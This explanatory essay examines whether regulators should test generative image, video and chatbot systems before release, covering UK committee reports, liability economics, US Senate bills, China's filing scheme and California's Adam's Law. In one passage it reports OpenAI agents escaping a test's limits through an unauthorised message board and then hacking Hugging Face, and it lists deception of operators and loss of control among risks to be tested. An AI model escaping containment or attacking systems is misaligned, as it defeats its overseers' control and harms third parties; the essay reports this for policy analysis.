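# Should regulators evaluate the risks of generative image, video and chatbot systems before deployment?

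## What these systems are, and what it means to check them before release

A generative AI system is a computer program that produces new text, images, video, audio or three-dimensional content on request. The best-known kinds are chatbots, which hold conversations, and image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions. Companies release these systems to very large numbers of people, mostly on their own judgement that the product is safe enough, and governments disagree about whether anyone outside the company should examine it first. In Britain, two parliamentary committees considered the question in autumn 2026. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reported the Joint Committee on Human Rights' finding that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release, or to stop the release of one that poses unacceptable risks. Two months later,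 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements, including the absence of any safety evidence before release.

### Four kinds of system

An image generator takes a written description (the "prompt"), a picture, or both as input. Developers train it on enormous numbers of captioned images so that it can produce pictures to fit captions it wasn't trained on. Many image generators start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt. If the user uploads a photograph with an instruction, the system edits the photograph, for example by changing the background or a person's clothes. The person in the photograph may be a stranger who doesn't know it is being edited.

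Video generators turn a description, a still image or an existing clip into a sequence of frames, often with matching sound. The hard part is keeping details such as faces and shadows consistent from one frame to the next. These systems can use a single portrait to make a clip in which the person appears to speak or act.

A 3D generator takes a description or a few photographs and produces a shape that the user can rotate, use in a video game or send to a 3D printer. The output is usually a mesh, a surface made of thousands of small triangles with colour laid over them. Some systems produce whole scenes that a viewer can move through.

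Chatbots run on large language models, which the computer scientist Neil Lawrence described to a UK Parliament committee as "a form of machine learning". Their behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than rules written by a programmer. The model takes in the text of the conversation so far, calculates which fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Its input usually includes material the user never sees, such as the company's standing instructions and notes saved from earlier chats. A companion chatbot is one that gives human-like responses and sustains a relationship with the user over many conversations.

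The four kinds of system overlap. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also edits photographs, so a rule for chatbots and a rule for image generators could both apply to it.

### The model, the system and the moment of release

The model is the trained network, in practice a very large file of numbers that turns an input into an output. The system is the product built on the model, including its filters, interface, memory and users. Two companies could build different systems on the same image model. One might sell a tool for furniture catalogues, open only to business accounts, with a filter that rejects any uploaded photograph containing a face. The other might put the model into a free phone app with no filter and advertise it to teenagers. The harms these two products could cause hardly overlap, even though the model is the same.

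A risk evaluation finds out which harms a system could cause, how likely and severe they are, and whether the safeguards are enough. It can test the model alone or the whole system, including its filters. Testing the model shows what it can produce, while testing the system shows what users can get out of it. People often confuse the two. In a Commons exchange carried by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the pre-release analysis of models by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images". But an analysis of a model may not cover the feature that causes the harm. The institute also had no legal right to examine that feature, because companies cooperate with the institute voluntarily.

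Some developers release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The download does not include the developer's surrounding system, so whoever builds a new system around the model can leave out the filters. The developer cannot recall the copies, which is why the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes these models as "difficult to control once released".

Release, or deployment, means making a system available to users outside the company. That covers launching an app, selling other businesses access to the model, running a trial with a limited group of customers, and publishing model weights. It does not cover use by the company's own staff, although the committee considers weak controls on internal use a separate gap.

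Release also includes a major change to a product that people already use. In January 2026, Tech.eu's *No AI can promise to be safe* described how a new image-editing feature in Grok let men alter pictures of women and children to remove their clothes and put them in sexualised positions. Grok had been on the market for years by then, so a rule that required checks only for new products would not have covered the change.

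The release of a physical product is easier to define than the release of an online chatbot. Under the British government's guide to the *Electrical Equipment (Safety) Regulations 2016* (2025), a finished item is "placed on the market" when somebody agrees, or offers, to transfer ownership or possession of it. This happens once for each toaster. A chatbot company transfers nothing, because users send text to its computers and get text back, and it can change the system overnight. Any scheme of checks before release therefore has to define how large a change counts as a new release.

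### How ordinary business software reaches the market

The natural comparison is with routine software, such as an accounting package or a customer database, which no authority examines before sale. The company tests it for its own commercial reasons, and large customers may insist on a security certificate, but the company can start selling whenever it wants.

The law mostly applies to software after its release. A business customer can sue under the contract if software fails to do what the seller promised. Consumers in Britain have a statutory right to digital content of satisfactory quality. Someone injured by careless design may have a remedy in negligence. Data-protection law governs what software does with personal information. It is a partial exception, because an organisation planning a high-risk use of personal data must assess the risks before it starts. But the organisation makes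 that assessment itself, and the assessment covers one use of data, which is much narrower than assessing whether the software is safe.

Most British AI products have entered the market on the same terms. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that AI is regulated in the country "only incidentally and not well", and that very few rules cover developing, fine-tuning, hosting, selling or buying it outside safety-critical fields such as medicine. The witness gave recruitment, benefits and tax administration as areas where AI is used but no regulator is responsible for it.

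### Levels of regulatory involvement

Between that baseline and a full licensing system there are several stopping places. In order of increasing involvement:

- No special duty. The company releases the product when it likes and answers to the general law, as the seller of accounting software does.
- Self-assessment. The law obliges the company to carry out and document its own risk evaluation. The file stays with the company, and a regulator sees it on request.
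- Filing with a regulator. The company does the same work and must also send it in. Officials can read it, query it and compare it with what rival companies have filed, but the release need not wait for their answer.
- Independent testing. A government body, or an outside evaluator that the company does not control, examines the system itself, where a filing gives officials only the company's account of it.
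- Approval, also called licensing. Nobody may supply the product until an authority has given permission.

The power to test a system and the power to stop its release do not always go together. An outside tester may find something alarming but be unable to stop the release, while an authority with full power to refuse it may do no testing of its own. Medicines regulators, for example, decide largely on the results of trials that the manufacturer ran or paid for. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists three separate gaps: the lack of a legal right of access to models, the lack of independent verification and the lack of a power to halt deployment.

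Testing can be fully independent without being compulsory. According to a government statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested over 30 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and its findings led to changes in models before deployment. UK law does not require companies to submit to this testing.

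A single regime can also apply different levels of checking to different products. The British government's *Product safety checks and balances on developing policy and legislation* describes a system in which manufacturers, importers and distributors have the main obligations, with independent test houses added "where required".

### Medicines and air fryers

Two British parliamentarians illustrated the difference in November 2026, in remarks that the Observer reported. David Davis, a Conservative MP, compared chatbots to medicines, while Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on children's safety online, compared them to air fryers.

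Medicines are the standard example of approval. *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* (2012) forbid anyone to sell or supply an unauthorised medicine, or to offer to do so. As the text stood in 2022, they also forbade making or holding such a product while knowing that somebody intended to sell it. Selling an authorised medicine outside the terms of its authorisation was also a breach. There was an exception for clinical trials, which produce the evidence a new medicine needs for approval.

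*The Electrical Equipment (Safety) Regulations 2016* (2016) cover air fryers, along with other equipment running on between 50 and 1,000 volts of alternating current. The manufacturer designs the fryer to meet the legal safety objectives, draws up technical documentation, carries out the conformity assessment itself, signs a declaration that the product conforms, and puts the conformity mark on it. The regulations call this procedure "internal production control", and it doesn't require an official laboratory to test new models before they go on sale.

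The outside check comes later. Under the *Electrical Equipment (Safety) Regulations 2016* guide, the manufacturer must keep the documents for ten years and show them to the enforcing authority on request. Where the risk to users warrants it, the manufacturer must also test samples of what it has sold, investigate complaints and keep a register of them. If a fryer is found to be dangerous, the manufacturer must tell the authority immediately and fix, withdraw or recall the product. Importers must make sure that the manufacturer did the assessment.

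Treating generative systems like either medicines or air fryers would therefore mean requiring more of them than of accounting software. Makers of both products must do safety work before the first sale, but a public authority has to be satisfied with that work for a medicine, while the manufacturer makes that judgment for an air fryer.

Neither medicines nor air fryers are a perfect comparison for these systems. A medicine is authorised on set terms, and it is hard to see what those terms would be for a product that both drafts letters and discusses a teenager's loneliness. A speaker in an earlier Lords debate, carried by Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI with drugs but partly avoided this problem by proposing prior approval for some uses and a ban on others. An air fryer is a fixed object that can hurt someone in only a few ways, mainly through shock and fire, and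 engineers have long-settled tests for those. British product law developed around such objects and has gaps in how it covers software.

### Risk, marginal risk and the three positions

Regulators and engineers use "risk" to mean a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Even a rare failure can happen often in a widely used system. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 conversations and handles ten million conversations a day. It would then give 100 dangerous replies a day. How much those replies matter depends on whether the advice would cause a minor inconvenience or a death. Multiplying likelihood by severity can give the same result for a frequent small harm and a very rare catastrophe, but people who accept the arithmetic may still think the catastrophe deserves stricter treatment.

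Marginal risk is the harm a system adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Suppose people in one town made ten fake nude pictures a year with photo-editing software, and 200 a year once a free generator appeared. The generator added 190 a year. If a second generator comes out and the total stays at 200, its marginal risk is close to zero, even though people also use it to make fakes. Estimates of marginal risk therefore depend heavily on which existing tools one compares a new system with, and disputes about marginal risk are often about that choice.

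In September 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited four AI companies to give evidence. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) includes one proposed question on whether companies should decide for themselves which models need independent safety testing, or whether the law should require testing before release. The British government has mostly preferred a third approach. In a statement that Parallel Parliament reproduces, it favours regulating nearly all AI "at the point of use", through rules on what people do with a system in a particular setting.

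Three positions cover most of the disagreement:

- Independent testing or approval before release: a body that the company does not control should examine a system, and on the stricter version give permission, before the public can use it.
- Assessment by the company under a regulator's eye: the company should have a legal duty to evaluate and document the risks of its own system, and a regulator should have the power to inspect that work and penalise failures.
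- Action on uses and harms after release: the company should decide when to release, and the law should deal with harmful uses, and with those responsible for them, as they appear.

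## The case for independent testing or approval before release

People who want outside checks before release argue that, for some activities, the threat of a lawsuit does not make companies careful enough, so the state should set rules in advance. In 1984 the Harvard economist Steven Shavell identified the conditions under which this is likely to be true, and generative systems meet some but not all of them. Supporters also point to releases that nobody can undo and to companies racing each other.

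### When rules set in advance work better than lawsuits

A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, and no official has to understand the product for this to work. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that decide whether the threat of paying is enough:

- whether the public authority or the company knows more about the risk
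- whether the company could pay in full for the harm
- whether the company would actually face a suit
- what each method costs to run.

Rules set in advance work better than lawsuits when the regulator knows more about the risks than the company, the company couldn't pay for the harm it caused, victims are unlikely to sue, and the rules are affordable to administer. Shavell thought that existing law broadly follows this pattern, leaving typical accidents to the courts and directly regulating many activities that threaten health or the environment.

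The case for testing generative systems before release is weakest on knowledge. The company has the model, the training data and the records of how people used earlier versions, while officials mostly see what the company shows them. Taken alone, this would favour relying on lawsuits instead. Supporters of testing can reply that governments know more about attackers. An intelligence agency has a better idea than a software company of which missing step is holding up a terrorist group's weapons project, and so of which chatbot answers would be dangerous. Supporters can also point out that the company's advantage is smaller than usual, because developers don't fully understand their own models. Neither reply helps much with fake nude images. A company can foresee without classified intelligence that people could use a photo-editing tool to undress strangers. In such cases, the company has the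 information it needs but lacks a strong enough reason to act.

A firm that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, which economists call "judgment-proof", can have too little reason to prevent that harm. Suppose a firm has £10 million in assets, and its product has a 1% chance of causing £100 million of harm. The expected harm is £1 million, but the firm can lose only its £10 million, so its own expected loss is £100,000. It would therefore turn down a £500,000 fix that removed the danger, even though the fix would prevent £1 million of expected harm.

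Two kinds of AI developer may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. The maker of a cheap undressing app may have almost nothing for a court to seize, and even a rich company could not pay for a catastrophe, such as an epidemic, that its model contributed to. In cases between these extremes, the developer can pay. For example, a large company can easily afford damages for the death of one chatbot user, so inability to pay is no reason to test the chatbot for that kind of harm.

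The chance that those responsible for a harm will escape a lawsuit is a stronger reason to test image and video generators before release than to test chatbots. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online may never learn who made it or with which tool. Even if she does, the user may be anonymous, the company may be abroad, and the case may cost more than a court would award. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists the difficulty of identifying the cause of a harm, the lack of an effective remedy and uncertain legal liability among the problems with Britain's existing protections. A saved chatbot conversation shows which product gave which reply, so the claimant knows whom to sue, although proving that the conversation caused the injury may still be hard. A government could also address these problems by making suits easier to bring, which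 would be cheaper than testing every product.

Lawsuits create administrative costs only after somebody has been hurt, while a testing scheme also creates them for products that would never have hurt anyone. That waste is small if the rule covers a dozen of the most powerful models a year, but it could be very large if the rule covers every app built on those models and every update to every app.

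The four conditions give good reason not to rely on lawsuits alone for catastrophes, developers without money and fakes that nobody can trace. They don't show that an outsider has to do the testing. Shavell uses "regulation" to mean any safety rule set in advance, such as a requirement to build a fire escape, so a legal duty on companies to assess their own systems would count too. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) found that regulators get rules wrong because they lack knowledge, that lawsuits deter too little because some injurers escape or can't pay, and that using both is generally better than using either alone. On that view, a company whose product passed a test should still be open to suits over the harm it causes.

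### Releases that nobody can undo

One argument for testing before release is that releasing an unsafe system may do irreversible harm, which could outweigh the harm from a delay. This argument is strongest for open-weight models, because developers can't recall them after release.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new model has a serious defect, and a test would find the defect half the time. The test then has a 1% chance of preventing the harm. If the company runs the model itself and would withdraw it after £20 million of damage, the test is worth £200,000 on average. If the company publishes the weights and the damage continues for years, reaching £2 billion, the same test is worth £20 million. A delay that costs £1 million would be worthwhile only in the second case.

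This is why most of the proposals explicitly cover open-weight models, and why the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counts weak safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap. The argument also applies, less strongly, to systems that the company keeps on its own computers, because switching off an image generator doesn't delete the fakes it has already made, and correcting a chatbot doesn't help a user who has already died.

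The calculation depends on how likely the test is to find the defect. If the chance is one in 100 rather than one in two, the test's value for the open-weight model falls to £400,000, which is less than the cost of the delay.

### Competition between companies

The other argument is that when testing is voluntary, competition can push companies to release systems sooner than they would like. Suppose two companies are about to release similar video generators, and each would like to spend two more months on safety. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other. Both may therefore release early, although both would have preferred a rule that made them wait. A legal requirement for testing applies to both companies, so neither loses customers to the other by taking the time to test.

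Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, has rejected the need for such a rule. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he says of the AI companies that "they can self-regulate" and should slow down if they want to. This assumes that one company can slow down without losing to the others, which contradicts the argument from competition. Two senators who want compulsory testing, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, told congressional leaders in a letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

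Competition between countries creates the same problem as competition between companies, but here it counts against testing. Johnson also warned that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its edge over China. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, carried by Parallel Parliament, a speaker attributed governments' "regulatory squeamishness" partly to this rivalry, saying that the US fears falling behind China and Britain fears impeding growth. A national rule can stop domestic companies from undercutting one another on safety, and it can bind foreign companies that want to sell in that country, but it does not bind a company that develops and sells its products elsewhere. The argument from competition is therefore strongest for a rule shared by all the main AI countries, or for one in a market that no large company can afford to leave.

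### The idea of an "FDA for algorithms"

Proposals for approval before release are older than ChatGPT. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2016), the US government lawyer Andrew Tutt suggested a federal agency that could keep the riskiest algorithms off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. He modelled it on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. A full law-review article followed in 2017.

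Tutt thought that most algorithms, such as those that recommend films or soap, needed no such treatment. The agency would have three levels of power. At the mildest, it would set standards, for example by classifying algorithms by how hard they are to predict. It could also require companies to disclose how their algorithms work. It would have to approve only "certain complex and dangerous algorithms" before they were sold. The company would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that satisfactory measures would prevent harmful misuse.

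Tutt's reason was that machine-learning systems fail in ways their makers can neither predict nor explain. One of his examples is Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Asked for a US city with airports named after a Second World War hero and a battle, Watson answered "Toronto". IBM's engineers could offer several explanations but weren't sure which was right, and they had no easy way to teach the program to avoid the mistake.

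Tutt was writing mainly about systems with one job, such as driving a car or making a diagnosis. The requirement about intended use is hard to apply to a general chatbot, as are the terms of a medicine's authorisation. The requirement about misuse is easier to apply. An agency could reasonably ask the maker of an image editor how it would stop people from using the editor to undress strangers in photos, whatever else the editor is for.

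Some people who want strong regulation have also criticised the idea. The AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of large technology companies, warned in *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* that approval could become "check-box certification", distract from existing enforcement powers, and let companies capture the agency. AI Now Institute (2024) added that Microsoft had lobbied for a licensing scheme, and asked whether licensing would increase scrutiny or favour incumbents. A large company can pay for a months-long approval process more easily than a start-up. In July 2024 the institute thought that any kind of enforcement before release seemed "like a distant prospect".

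### What supporters ask for in Britain

By late 2026 the idea had become much more prominent in politics, partly because of incidents in the companies' own tests. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described one in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister. In July several OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Onwurah asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

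The incident supports stricter oversight in general, but it is weaker evidence for a check at release. The agents did their damage during a test, before a rule that covers only public release would have applied.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry in October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). In its report of 18 November, the committee praises the AI Security Institute's work but says that the institute "is not a regulator". In its view, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

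Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to such testing at a summit the previous November. MPs asked the next government to name the developers that had refused.

Filling four of the ten gaps the committee identifies would create a working scheme of legal access to models, independent verification, safety evidence before release and a power to halt deployment. The committee makes recommendations on all ten gaps and does not consider checks before release sufficient. It also wants a duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention.

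The Joint Committee on Human Rights, the other parliamentary committee to take up the question, wants a new body to oversee the entire AI supply chain, as Woollacott reported.

On 5 December the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, joined the call for independent testing before release. Blaise Metreweli warned that rogue actors could use AI to develop weapons and attack infrastructure, according to Arab News' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). Metreweli wants developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, and wants independent evaluation to become as established in AI as safety assessment is in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The proposals include open-weight models. Metreweli also compared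 worldwide spending on AI, at more than £2 trillion a year, with the AI Security Institute's £80 million budget. The ratio is 25,000 to 1, although the institute was never meant to check all AI worldwide.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British testing law the next day. In October, however, the government proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would give it wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). This power would be weaker than a requirement to test every new model, since the government could choose never to use it.

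### Proposals in the United States and elsewhere

Some heads of AI companies are asking for outside tests. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would test the most advanced models before release. *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the body would look for threats to national security, including dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity risks and ways to get round a model's safeguards. It would cover American and foreign models, both open and closed.

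Hassabis would model the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, run by the industry under a government regulator's supervision. Such a body could probably hire experts faster than a ministry and pay them more. But it would be testing its own member companies, so whether the testing counts as independent depends on who appoints the board and who can overrule it.

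The most detailed legislative proposal is Hawley and Blumenthal's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system, or publish one as open source, without meeting these duties. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

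The tests would measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, attempts by a system to deceive its operators, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Testers would try to break a system's safeguards as skilled attackers would, and would give the developer a formal report.

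The bill makes testing compulsory but does not require approval. A developer that has cooperated with the programme may release its system even if the report is alarming. The sponsors leave the harder decision about approval for later. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

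The bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced. In June 2026, Legisletter's bill tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, showed no later action. Its sponsors were still pressing for a vote in mid-September 2026. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and that the bill would "put a little more process around it". If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

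Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a separate draft by Senate negotiators that would have gone further. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

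Support is broader internationally, but it does not extend to the US or China, where most of the leading developers are based. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before a model's launch and assessment by qualified external experts with enough access to judge the risks. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore were among the signatories, while the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were not (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

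### How China checks systems before launch

China did not sign, but it already runs the largest scheme of pre-release checks. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, effective that August. The measures apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies that use a model only internally.

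A provider is legally required to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". Officials interpret these terms as covering most chatbots and image generators that are open to the public, although a narrower reading might cover only services that spread news or organise groups.

The process has four main steps:

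1. The company assesses its system against an official standard, or hires an outside assessor to do so.
2. It sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, together with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and other documents.
3. Officials review the file and put questions of their own to the system.
4. The provincial office passes the case to the national regulator, which adds the service to a public list if it is satisfied.

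An app that only connects to a model already on the list can usually go through a lighter local registration. The process is legally a filing, but it works much more like approval because a public service is not supposed to launch until the filing is complete.

The official standard turns the assessment into numbers. The regulator's standards committee published a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024. A national standard built on the same approach, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect in November 2025. National standards of this type are formally voluntary, but providers use them to prepare their filings. The 2024 document set these minimum requirements:

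| What the assessor checks | Size of question bank | Sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | none | 4,000 items | at least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 2,000 | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the system should refuse | 500 | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the system should not refuse | 500 | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

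Without the last row, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive. Some of the questions the chatbot should answer are about China's political system, history and culture, so it has to discuss these subjects acceptably.

The pass rates are less strict than they look. A system can give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 test questions and still pass. A sample of that size is also far too small to reveal a rare failure, such as one dangerous reply in 100,000.

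The regulator had listed 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and it has added more since. These figures suggest that a government can check generative systems in large numbers and that an AI industry can survive such checks. They don't show that the checks make the products safer, which would require comparing the harm done by services that went through the process with the harm done by similar services that did not.

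### What the Chinese tests look for

One objection is that China's system exists to control political speech, so it has little to teach countries that want to prevent injuries. The 2024 document gives this objection considerable support. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of "core socialist values", includes inciting the overthrow of the state and damaging the country's image. The provider needs at least 50 test questions for each risk in this group and in the group on discrimination, but only 20 for each of the other risks. The bank of questions the system should refuse has to cover only those two groups.

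The tests also cover other risks, so the objection is too strong if it means that they don't. The first group also includes terrorism, violence and pornography. Other groups cover privacy, damage to reputation, the use of a person's likeness, and harm to physical or mental health. Those are close to the harms that British and American critics of image generators and companion chatbots complain about. The document mentioned help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves as longer-term concerns, but it set no minimum number of test questions for them.

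In December 2025 the regulator also published draft rules to address emotional harm from chatbots that simulate a personality and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, a provider would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over when a user talks explicitly about suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship. A provider would have to carry out a security assessment when it launched human-like features, and again when the service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The repeat assessment could catch risks that a single check before launch would miss, because the risks of a companion chatbot depend partly on how many people come to rely on it.

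The Chinese case is therefore mixed evidence for supporters of approval. Companies do go through the approval process, and it can cover harms to individuals. But it also enforces political censorship, and a company has no practical way to launch a public chatbot that its government dislikes. Supporters in democracies would answer that the problem is who writes the test and whether anyone can challenge it. The British committee takes this view when it says that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. A published standard, a right of appeal to a court and a tester separate from ministers would make abuse harder, though a future government could weaken any of them.

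The choice of test also matters when nobody intends censorship. Metreweli, Hassabis and the two senators are mainly worried about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a testing body designed around those concerns might never check whether an image editor will digitally undress a schoolgirl in a photograph. The senators define loss of control broadly enough to include a system that breaks its designers' rules, which might cover some of these cases, but it would not cover a product whose designers had made no rule against them.

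## The case for assessment by the company, checked by the regulator

Under a middle position between outside testing and no checks, the company assesses its own product and a regulator checks the assessment. Britain regulates air fryers in roughly this way, and the European Union and California have written versions of the idea into laws on AI models, chatbots and large online platforms.

### Why give the job to the company

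The company knows its product best. An outside tester with a few weeks' access has to work out much of what the company's engineers already know. This advantage is greatest for harms that develop slowly. A single reply rarely shows that a teenager is coming to depend on a chatbot, but the company can see from its logs that the same account has been active past midnight for forty nights. Shavell treated a company's superior knowledge as a reason to prefer lawsuits to rules. A duty to self-assess is still a rule, but it lets the company, which knows most, choose the tests and safeguards.

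Self-assessment can also keep up with frequent releases. If 40 companies each made one significant change to a chatbot every month, a testing body would face 480 changes a year. If each change took one team three weeks to assess, the body would need nearly 30 full-time teams, and every change would wait at least three weeks, including changes meant to fix a danger. A company can assess a change while its engineers are still building it. This argument is weaker against proposals such as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which would cover only models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

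A dated, written assessment also provides evidence after somebody gets hurt, when much of the dispute is about what the company knew. If the assessment lists the danger, the company knew about it. If it leaves out an obvious danger, the company did the work badly. If there is no assessment, the company has broken the law, and a regulator can act without proving that the product injured anyone. Brinsa (2026), in *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*, adds that a good record helps the company, which can use it in its defence if a family or regulator later argues that the danger was foreseeable.

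Industry groups see a drawback in the same record. In a letter to California senators on behalf of five trade bodies, the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued that companies keep their internal risk analyses confidential partly to avoid legal exposure, and that forced disclosure would discourage candour. This is plausible, because a lawyer who expects a jury to read a document will tell the engineers to write less in it. The effect is probably strongest when the company must publish everything and weaker when only a regulator can read the file.

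### What Adam's Law requires before release

California's Senate Bill 1119 applies this approach to chatbots that children use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties take effect on 1 July 2027. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI.

The law covers companion chatbots, which it defines by what they can do, including meeting a user's social needs. A chatbot can qualify even if the company doesn't market it as a companion, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots too. The law exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and stand-alone voice assistants, as well as chatbots that a college offers only for educational use or an employer offers only to its staff.

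An operator, meaning anyone who makes such a chatbot available in California, must first either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. An operator that excludes under-18s has to do little more than explain publicly how it does so. The duty to assess risks applies to operators that let children in.

These operators must carry out the assessment before they offer a new or "substantially modified" chatbot. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), loosely defines a substantial modification as an update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". Giving a chatbot a memory of past conversations would surely count, but retraining it to sound a little warmer might not, even though a warmer tone could do more to make a lonely child dependent on it. The operator makes the first judgement about which changes qualify.

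The assessment has to deal with four kinds of harm that a child's use of the chatbot could cause:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- unlawful discrimination.

For each of these, the operator describes the methods and summarises the results of any evaluation it ran. It also cites the public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and research it consulted, and names any child-safety experts who helped it develop new tests. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must explain why it did nothing more. That requirement is sensible because a developer can train a model to do well on a published test without making it safer in conversation. One assessment can cover several comparable chatbots, and a company can reuse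 an assessment it made under another law if the scope is similar.

China's technical document set minimum scores and sample sizes, but California's law has no pass mark. The operator picks its own tests and decides what counts as a good result. It must then "take and document measures that reasonably mitigate" any risk identified in the assessment. The weakness is that this duty covers only "identified" risks, so a company that looks less hard has less to fix. The law partly limits this by requiring the assessment to be "comprehensive" and by defining risks as those that are reasonably foreseeable, so an operator would be in much more trouble for overlooking an obvious risk than a subtle one.

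The legislature set some rules that apply whatever the operator's assessment finds. A child's account must start with push notifications and memory of past conversations switched off, and with limits of one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, with a qualified exception on memory for users aged 16 and 17. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child or discouraging the child from taking breaks.

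### Who checks the Californian assessments

Operators publish only a "high-level" child safety policy. They don't have to publish the assessment itself or file it with the state. An independent auditor provides the outside check and can see any documents the audit reasonably requires.

The later part of the statute, which contains the audit provisions, has two alternative versions (CalMatters, 2026). The second applies if a companion bill on auditors takes effect by January 2027. Newsom also signed that bill (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), so the second version should apply. The companion bill creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence (CIO Dive).

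A chatbot already on the market needs its first audit by 1 January 2029, eighteen months after the duty to assess begins. One that launches after that date needs an audit before its launch. Audits then follow every two years, with an extra one before any substantial modification that the operator's own assessment shows to be riskier for children. The law therefore requires an outside check before some releases. However, the auditor examines only the operator's controls, policies and records, including records of how it tested its safeguards, and has no duty to test the chatbot directly. Nobody has the power to refuse permission for a release. Operators also have an incentive to find no increase in risk to children, because that finding lets them avoid the extra audit.

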